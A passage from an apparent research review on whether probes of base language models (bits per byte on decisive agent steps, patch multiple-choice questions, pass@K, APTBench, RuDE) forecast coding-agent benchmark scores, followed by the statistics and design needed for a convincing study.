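| GLM 4.5 Air | 35.6 | 10.8 | 57.6 |
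| Gemma 4 26B | 34.8 | 10.8 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 28.7 | 2.5 | 38.8 |

Size alone doesn't explain the agreement. Qwen has 35 billion parameters and GLM 4.5 Air has 106 billion, but Qwen is ahead on both probes and after post-training.

But much of the agreement comes from the wide gap between the best and worst models. Among the six best, the correlation is 0.60 for Patch MCQ and 0.78 for pass@32. A laboratory is more likely to choose between models like these than between models as far apart as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron Nano. Noise in the end-task scores may explain some of the mismatch, since the top three agents are within 2.6 points of one another and each score has a sampling error of about 1.8 points.

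Yu and colleagues also compared the probes with six scores from existing coding tests. The table includes correlations with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work.

| Test of the base model | What the model does | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes short functions | −0.394 | −0.571 |
| MBPP | Writes short functions | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| CRUXEval, inputs | Finds an input that produces a given output | 0.394 | 0.201 |
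| LiveCodeBench | Solves competition problems | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval, outputs | Predicts a function's output | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| RepoBench | Completes code using other files | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| Patch MCQ | Chooses the working edit | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| pass@32 | Finishes the fix | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Decisive-Action BPB | Assigns a probability to the working edit | 0.964 | 0.833 |

They attribute the weak results to the base models' scores being too close together. MBPP scores run from 67.2 to 86.0, while the finished agents' scores run from 38.8 to 80.6. But RepoBench scores have an even narrower range, 73.2 to 82.8, and still predict well. The kind of skill tested probably matters too. Fixing a repository issue involves code in several files and some reasoning about what the code does when it runs, and writing a short function from a description requires less of both.

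Output prediction is the most interesting of these tests because it measures one fairly specific skill. Its correlation of 0.758 is higher than chance would usually produce with ten models. But the result is easy to overrate, because it is the second best of six and the matching test, input prediction, did much worse. Yu and colleagues point out that a laboratory could not have known beforehand, from these results, which of the six tests to use.

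### How much depends on the settings

The three probes involve many choices, such as which benchmark supplies the runs and how many attempts a model gets. If the correlations changed a lot with these choices, the highest correlations might be partly due to luck. The table shows the correlation with SWE-bench Verified for each source of runs.

| Source of the runs | BPB | Patch MCQ | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
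| DeepSWE | 0.964 | 0.867 | 0.951 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Bits per byte (BPB) is the most stable measure. Patch MCQ is much less stable, and its correlation with DeepSWE questions falls to 0.806 if the model can't reason before answering. Patch MCQ isn't clearly better than RepoBench, which is simpler to run. For pass@K with runs from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation is 0.988 with 8 or 16 attempts. It drops to 0.906 with 32 because the strongest models then solve up to 84% of the cases and are harder to tell apart.

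Finding the decisive step improves the forecast only modestly. When Yu and colleagues averaged BPB over every step of a run, the rank correlation was 0.915. Using only the decisive step raised it to 0.964, while the Pearson correlation barely changed (0.960 to 0.965). It also corrected the order of two pairs of models. One pair was Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.5 35B, whose agents are only 2.1 points apart and which pass@32 puts in the wrong order.

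Another check suggests why the choice of step matters so little. Yu and colleagues scored each of the four Patch MCQ options by bits per byte and took the best-scoring option as the model's answer. On DeepSWE questions, the ten models were right 26.9% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. So the measure that ranks models best hardly separates working edits from failing ones. It may predict well mainly because stronger base models are better at predicting this kind of text in general.

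The theory behind the probes fits pass@K better than it fits bits per byte (BPB). *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that post-training succeeds only if the base model already gives enough probability to good answers. It also warns that cross-entropy, the average surprise that BPB measures, can be a poor predictor of later performance. A model might give little probability to one agent's exact edit but plenty to other edits that work, which pass@K would count and BPB would not. This might be why pass@K predicts Terminal-Bench scores better, although BPB predicts SWE-bench Verified scores slightly better.

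### Different laboratories, different post-training

Each laboratory post-trained its models in its own way, so the end-task scores reflect the post-training as well as the base models. Yu and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning three base models identically, on 16.8 billion tokens each.

| Base model | After identical fine-tuning (%) | Published score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2 | 69.2 |
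| Nemotron Super | 53.1 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 |

The three models stayed in the same order, and each scored 7 to 10 points below its published figure. Differences in post-training don't seem to have decided their ranking.

With runs from SWE-Bench Pro, all three probes ranked the models in this order. A single probe would do so by chance one time in six. With runs from DeepSWE, the source of the main results, BPB and Patch MCQ each ranked one pair of models in the wrong order. Yu and colleagues say that three models are too few for a precise estimate.

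The published scores don't suggest that NVIDIA's own models, which are three of the ten in the main comparison, drive the result. Including them could matter if the researchers had tuned the probes to models they knew well, but without them the correlation is still 0.89 for Patch MCQ and 0.95 for pass@32.

A more serious complication is that some laboratories now include records of agents' work in pretraining, which would make agent runs more familiar to the base model and could also make it a better agent later. Qin, Huang and colleagues followed one of their own models through pretraining. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the stage that first included such records, although that stage also introduced much longer inputs. If familiarity with agent runs explains the link between probe scores and later agent performance, the probes would still be useful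 for choosing a model but less useful for improving one. A laboratory could raise the scores by adding agent records without an equal gain in the finished agent.

### The state of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores by the time Yu and colleagues published their study. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that other developers still report them with warnings. Anthropic, for example, states in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks for memorised answers flagged some of the problems. Ganhotra argues that every published score should come with an audit of the benchmark and a second score on any cleaner part of it.

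Memorised fixes can't easily explain the correlations with the DeepSWE probes. Remembering a fix from a public repository raises an agent's end-task score but doesn't help its base model on the probes' newly written tasks. This should weaken the correlation, unless the models that memorise more are also better at everything else. Probe results also correlated with scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages, at 0.976, 0.927 and 0.945. Anthropic's memorisation warning applies to that benchmark too.

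Overly strict tests are a bigger problem for Patch MCQ. OpenAI found that 35.5% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that required details the issue didn't mention. In one case, the tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so they failed any correct fix that used another name. Patch MCQ would label such a fix as wrong and penalise a model for choosing it. SWE-Bench Pro also has many broken tasks, which may be one reason Patch MCQ did poorly with runs from it.

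### APTBench and RuDE

Two earlier sets of probes also test whether base models can recognise good work before they can produce it. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) turned successful agent runs into multiple-choice questions and short completions. The software engineering part has 3,727 questions. In some, the model chooses the next step of a repair or the patch that fixes an issue. In others, it writes the next command, and the answer must match exactly.

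APTBench is meant as an alternative to general tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. APTBench scores tracked the agents' results much more closely, especially without the questions that had very long inputs.

When Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on their own ten base models, its software engineering average correlated at 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified, slightly better than Patch MCQ. They also audited 1,682 of APTBench's multiple-choice questions and judged 727 of them (43.2%) invalid, because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally good. In one question, options A and C had identical text, but only A counted as correct.

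| Question type | What the model chooses | Invalid (%) | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix Patch | The patch that fixes an issue | 27.2 | 0.830 |
| Plan | The next step of a repair | 33.3 | 0.806 |
| Test Patch | The test that exposes a bug | 42.5 | 0.316 |
| Handle Error | The solution to an installation problem | 90.5 | 0.770 |

Researchers with a competing method ran the audit using automated review, so the exact shares are open to question. But if they are roughly right, a test can rank models well even when nine-tenths of its questions are faulty. Qin, Xi and colleagues made the wrong answers for Handle Error by removing, adding or reordering steps in the official answer. A strong base model may be good at spotting the unaltered answer, even if that answer doesn't address the question.

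APTBench also tests web research, with questions on planning searches, citing sources and writing up answers. The average score on these questions predicted the coding agents' ranking slightly better than the software engineering average did, with a correlation of 0.903. The best single score measured how closely a model's short answers to research questions in Chinese matched the reference wording. Its correlation was 0.988, higher than that of any probe built from DeepSWE, though luck probably contributed because it was the best of 19 scores. Even so, it is hard to argue that the decisive step captures something special about coding if a score for summarising web pages in Chinese predicts the ranking equally well.

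By contrast, the APTBench questions about locating a bug, a skill that agents need, had a correlation of only 0.377. These questions may have been too hard, since the models in the original study scored between 22% and 34% on them, and guessing would be expected to score 25%.

RuDE, the other set of probes, doesn't include coding. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, wrote pairs of answers in which one meets every item on a checklist and the other breaks one or more. The score is the share of pairs for which the base model finds the better answer more probable:

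score = pairs with p(better answer) > p(worse answer) ÷ all pairs

Researchers tested 16 base models on medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. The base models' scores had Pearson correlations above 0.9 with those of their post-trained versions.

Li and colleagues also trained three of the models the same way on medical questions. As RuDE predicted, Qwen3 4B overtook the larger but older Qwen2.5 7B. But the older model preferred the better medical answer only 40.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. It may have had trouble with the question format, in which case RuDE partly measured how well a model handles multiple-choice questions.

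### Narrow probes and accurate forecasts

A low score on a narrow diagnostic probe points to something specific that the model lacks. The three probes built on the decisive step don't do this, because a model can fail them for several reasons. To finish the Django fix, for example, it has to follow the earlier steps, know the difference between `$` and `\Z`, and write a valid command. Like the classifiers that Bi and colleagues trained on vulnerability labels, pass@K is best understood as a version of the end task that takes fewer resources to run.

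Tests that combine many abilities have an advantage in forecasting because the end task also combines many abilities. They also reflect general strength more directly than narrow tests do, and general strength probably accounts for most of the difference between ten models from different laboratories.

*PACE* (2026) takes this further by choosing test items only for how well they predict. It uses 100 non-agentic questions from ordinary tests. For models left out of the selection, its forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores had an average error of 2.09 points and a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the actual scores. The small error and modest correlation suggest that many of the models had similar scores. Since the method selects questions for their predictive value, a low score on them wouldn't identify a missing skill.

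The trade-off isn't strict, since output prediction is fairly narrow and still did better than most ordinary coding tests. A laboratory that only needs to choose a base model would be better off with BPB or pass@K. If it also wanted to know what to fix, a poor result on output prediction would at least give it a place to start.

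## What a convincing test of the link would need

Yu and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, and the CAT-score matched the summarization ranking for only three of them. To establish that narrow probes predict practical performance, researchers would need many more models. They would also have to show that the probes measure something besides how good a model is in general. Such a study looks feasible because other researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

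### How many models

Three models will fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and four models one time in 24. A perfect ordering of four models would therefore just meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but only if the researchers tested a single probe and named it beforehand. With 15 independent probes, the chance that at least one puts four models in the right order by chance is 1 − (23/24)¹⁵, or 47%.

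Ten models are better, but a correlation based on ten is still imprecise. Yu and colleagues publish no intervals and call their correlations indicative. A formula in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives rough 95% limits for a correlation r from n models:

limits = tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × √((1 + r²/2) ÷ (n − 3)))

For RepoBench's correlation of 0.830, arctanh(r) is 1.188 and the margin is 0.859. The limits are tanh(0.329) and tanh(2.047), which are about 0.32 and 0.97. A simpler formula omits the r²/2 term and gives a slightly narrower interval.

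| Test of the base model | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Rough 95% interval | Simpler formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive-Action BPB | 0.964 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| RepoBench | 0.830 | 0.32 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.83 to 0.34 | −0.82 to 0.31 |

The link for BPB is strong even at the low end of its interval, while the link for RepoBench could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. Both formulas also treat the models as independent, but three of the ten are from NVIDIA and two are from DeepSeek, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

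A narrow probe is unlikely to reach 0.964. Suppose its true correlation with an end task is 0.5, which would still be useful for making a shortlist. The number of models that gives a study an 80% chance of detecting this is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(0.5))² + 3 ≈ 29

So a study needs about 30 models. For a true correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85.

### Noise in the scores

These numbers assume perfectly measured scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives √(p(1 − p) ÷ N) as a rule of thumb for the standard error of a model's score, where p is the share of the N problems it solves. When two models attempt the same problems, the difference between their scores usually has about the same standard error.

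For a model that solves 70% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, the standard error is 2.0 points, so two such models must differ by about 4 points before their order is reliable. By this standard, seven of the 45 pairs among Yu and colleagues' ten agents are too close to rank reliably, if each score comes from one attempt per problem.

Averaging over repeated attempts at each problem makes much smaller differences between models detectable. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a model scoring near 50% must lead another by 11 points in an ordinary comparison for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the two models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

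Noise also increases the number of models needed. If real differences between models account for 80% of the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.4. Detecting that takes about 47 models instead of 30.

Researchers could also drop noisy probes at the start. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divided the spread of different models' scores on a benchmark by how much one model's score varies over its last few training checkpoints. The higher a benchmark's ratio, the better the ranking of small models on it predicted the ranking of models with a billion parameters (a correlation of 0.791).

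The same ratio would work for probes. If probe scores run from 60% to 70% and vary by 0.5 points between checkpoints, the ratio is about 20. If they run from 97% to 99% and vary by 0.4 points, it is about 5. This calculation doesn't use any end-task scores, so it can't bias the forecast.

### General ability as a common cause

Even with enough models, a correlation could mean only that some models are better at everything. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that correlations between benchmarks, including HumanEval, averaged 0.82. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors like these often stand in for model size.

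A partial correlation estimates how closely the probe (P) and the end task (E) would agree among models of the same size (S):

partial correlation = (r(PE) − r(PS) × r(ES)) ÷ √((1 − r(PS)²)(1 − r(ES)²))

If scores on a probe and an end task correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with model size at 0.85, the partial correlation controlling for size is (0.80 − 0.7225) ÷ (1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. Most of the apparent link disappears, and detecting a correlation that small would take about 100 models.

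Even the remaining 0.28 could be spurious, because size is an imperfect measure of general ability. Suppose the probe and the end task are related only through general ability, with which each correlates at 0.894, and size correlates with general ability at 0.95. The probe and the end task then correlate with each other at 0.894², or 0.80, and with size at 0.894 × 0.95, or 0.85. These are the same figures as before, so the partial correlation is again 0.28, even though this probe measures only general ability.

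Testing more models would not solve this problem. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that such false positives are most common in large samples, with rates approaching 100% in some cases. They recommend statistical models that account for measurement error. For code models, that would mean estimating general ability from several benchmarks instead of relying on parameter counts alone.

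Controlling for general ability can also hide a real effect. Learning to follow data flow might make a model better at programming in general, which might then make it better at repair. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the correlations and the statistical test are the same whether the third variable is a common cause of the other two or a step between them. Telling these cases apart takes an experiment that changes how well the model follows data flow.

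### Cheap predictors that a probe has to beat

A probe is useful for choosing a base model only if it improves on information that is easier to get, such as model size, pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) or the score on one general benchmark. Yu and colleagues include several coding benchmarks for comparison but no forecast based on size.

Pretraining loss can be a strong alternative predictor. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 tasks, none of them in programming. They also measured perplexity, a version of loss, on articles and posts too recent for the models to have seen. For base models, perplexity rankings before fine-tuning agreed with task rankings afterwards at an average Kendall's tau of 0.78, meaning that about 89% of model pairs were in the same order.

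Loss, measured as perplexity, was a much worse predictor in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025), which compared 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model. When two versions were compared, the one with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning less than half the time. Scores on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt were better predictors, but the best forecasts still got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

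The two results are compatible. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so perplexity could predict well largely by separating big models from small ones. The 50 versions were all the same size and differed in their pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that task scores closely followed a linear trend with loss in only 39% of cases.

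A convincing study would therefore include both about 100 public models of different sizes and about 50 model versions of the same size. Size can't explain a correlation in the second group, and 50 models are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.39.

In each group, researchers would make one forecast of practical task performance from size, loss and a general benchmark, and another that adds the probe score. Adding the score would support the link if it reduced the error on new models by a worthwhile amount, such as a tenth, but an unchanged error would count against the link, however strongly the score correlated with task performance on its own.

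### Forecasts fixed in advance

Researchers should publish their forecasts before they run the end tasks. They should name the probe, the layer and the formula, and say how large an improvement would matter. This rules out a search through thousands of combinations like the one Zhu and colleagues ran.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026) is an example of this practice. It used Claude models to develop coding-agent benchmarks, then froze the benchmarks and tested two OpenAI models on them. Before the test, it predicted that GPT-5.5 would do better than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Runs that produced no output counted as failures.

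That forecast was easy because newer models are usually better. A probe study should predict the scores of dozens of models, including pairs that the probe and the simple predictors rank in opposite orders. Correct predictions on those pairs would be especially good evidence for the link. If the named probe failed but a different one worked, that would count against the original claim, and the second probe would need its own test on new models.

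### Families that the forecast has not seen

Leaving out whole model families prevents a forecast from succeeding only because it was fitted to related models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used scores on five benchmarks to predict a model's other scores, and on most datasets the predictions were less accurate for a left-out family than for models left out at random. In a collection of tests for embedding models, R-squared was 0.868 for one left-out family and 0.318 for another.

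The drop isn't always large. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) estimated scores from a tenth of each benchmark's questions and reached Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 on left-out families, depending on the method. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends models for a given task, lost less than five points of ranking quality when its training data excluded all modern families. None of the three studies tested diagnostic probes, whose results may depend more on a model's design than benchmark scores do.

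Families also reduce the effective number of models. Take 100 models in 20 families of five, and suppose that family accounts for 70% of the variation in both the probe scores and the end-task scores. A standard adjustment gives:

effective number = 100 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 34

A sample of 100 models from 50 families would be more informative, since the same formula gives it an effective size of 67. The link would gain support if the probe still improved on the easily obtained predictors for families left out when the forecast was fitted. If the improvement appeared only when the data already included other members of a family, the probe would mostly be detecting which models are related.

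### Several end tasks, before and after fine-tuning

A convincing test needs more than one practical benchmark, because these benchmarks rank models differently and a probe can't predict both of two different rankings perfectly. Yu and colleagues' figures for the ten finished agents give a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth and sixth.

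The study should include at least bug detection, code completion and repository repair, and researchers should say beforehand which tasks they expect each probe to predict best. For example, a data-flow probe should be better at predicting whether a model finds misused variables than whether it writes good summaries. If each probe best predicts the tasks that need the skill it tests, that would be evidence for a specific link, whereas general ability would be the simpler explanation if all the probes predicted every task about equally well.

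This is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks for construct validity and offers a checklist for new benchmarks. For diagnostic probes, a useful check would be to measure each skill in two ways. Knowledge of data flow, for example, could be measured with a linear probe and with a set of questions. If the two measures ranked models very differently, a correct prediction from one of them would not show that knowledge of data flow was responsible.

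Researchers should also fine-tune all the models in the same way, because some were already trained on tasks like the test during pretraining. They should run every probe and end task before and after fine-tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, so 100 models and three tasks would be manageable, at least for smaller models.

But fine-tuning may leave narrow probes less to predict. In the same experiment, the average agreement between two tasks' rankings rose from a tau of 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning, and the share of variation explained by one factor rose from 70% to 86%. Among the Qwen models alone, that share reached 93%. If programming tasks behave the same way, specific skills and noise together would account for 14% or less of the variation.

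The best answer to Karmakar and Robbes's question would be evidence that probe scores measured before fine-tuning predict end-task scores afterwards, even among models that started with the same end-task score. If only probe scores measured after fine-tuning predicted performance, probes might help describe fine-tuned models but would not help anyone choose a base model.

### Forecasts for individual problems

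For item-level prediction, the main difficulty is that some problems are hard for every model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, deal with this by using a method from school testing. It gives each agent an ability and each problem a difficulty:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Ge and colleagues used the issue text, repository, tests and reference solution to predict the difficulty of problems that no agent had attempted. On SWE-bench Verified, this gave an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 when using only each agent's average success rate and 0.945 when the results for every problem were known. A probe therefore has to improve on something like 0.841, since beating the 0.5 expected from guessing would be easy.

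A diagnostic probe could enter the formula as an extra term. For each repair problem, every model would trace the functions that the reference fix changes. The score would be 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty + c × probe score)

If a model's ability equals a problem's difficulty, its chance of success is 50% after a wrong trace and, with c = 0.5, 62% after a correct one. A value of c clearly above zero would be evidence for the link, because the other two terms already account for model ability and problem difficulty. If c were near zero across many models, that would be evidence against the link and would extend Beger and Dutta's result for one model.

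The difficulty figures should come from other models' actual results, not from predictions. Otherwise the probe could improve the forecast just by picking up difficulty that the predictions missed, which is the same problem as with size and general ability.

Ge and colleagues report that running an agent through SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so running 100 agents once each would cost $35,000 to $50,000. Their forecasting method needs data on each model, so a new model would first have to attempt a few problems for researchers to estimate its ability.

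### Training the probed skill

To find out whether a skill improves performance, researchers have to change the skill, and training does this more cleanly than the removal experiments. They would train two copies of a base model on the same programs and give only one copy material that teaches the probed skill.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Symbolic execution analyses a program using symbols in place of specific inputs, so one analysis can cover many possible runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on traces from 3,208 C files and compared it with a copy trained on the files alone. They tested whether each model could tell if a program had a given property. The second copy let them separate the effect of the traces from the effect of reading more C.

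*Do Code Semantics Help?* also has a control without traces. The table compares the published scores for that control with those for training on plain-English descriptions of program runs, in the version labelled GPT-4o. All scores are percentages.

| Base model | Traces in training | Predicting outputs | Repairing code | Writing code, MBPP | Writing code, BigCodeBench | Writing code, LiveCodeBench |
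|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 54.0 | 29.1 | 59.1 | 31.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 58.0 | 22.2 | 59.4 | 31.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | No | 56.6 | 39.2 | 75.9 | 45.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Yes | 58.1 | 37.0 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 31.5 |

Llama's output prediction improved by 4 points, but its repair score fell by almost 7 and its code writing hardly changed on two of the three benchmarks. This pattern counts against a causal link, but it isn't decisive, because this was the best of five trace formats for Llama's output prediction, and the drop in repair may come from something else in the training material. With another format, Llama's output prediction rose by 1.4 points and repair by 0.3.

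A stronger experiment would use several base models and several amounts of training. If larger gains on the probe came with larger gains in repair, while performance on tasks that don't need the skill stayed the same, the skill would very probably be helping with repair. If probe scores rose substantially in most models and repair didn't improve, the skill probably wouldn't be helping. If the training didn't raise probe scores at all, the experiment wouldn't answer the question.
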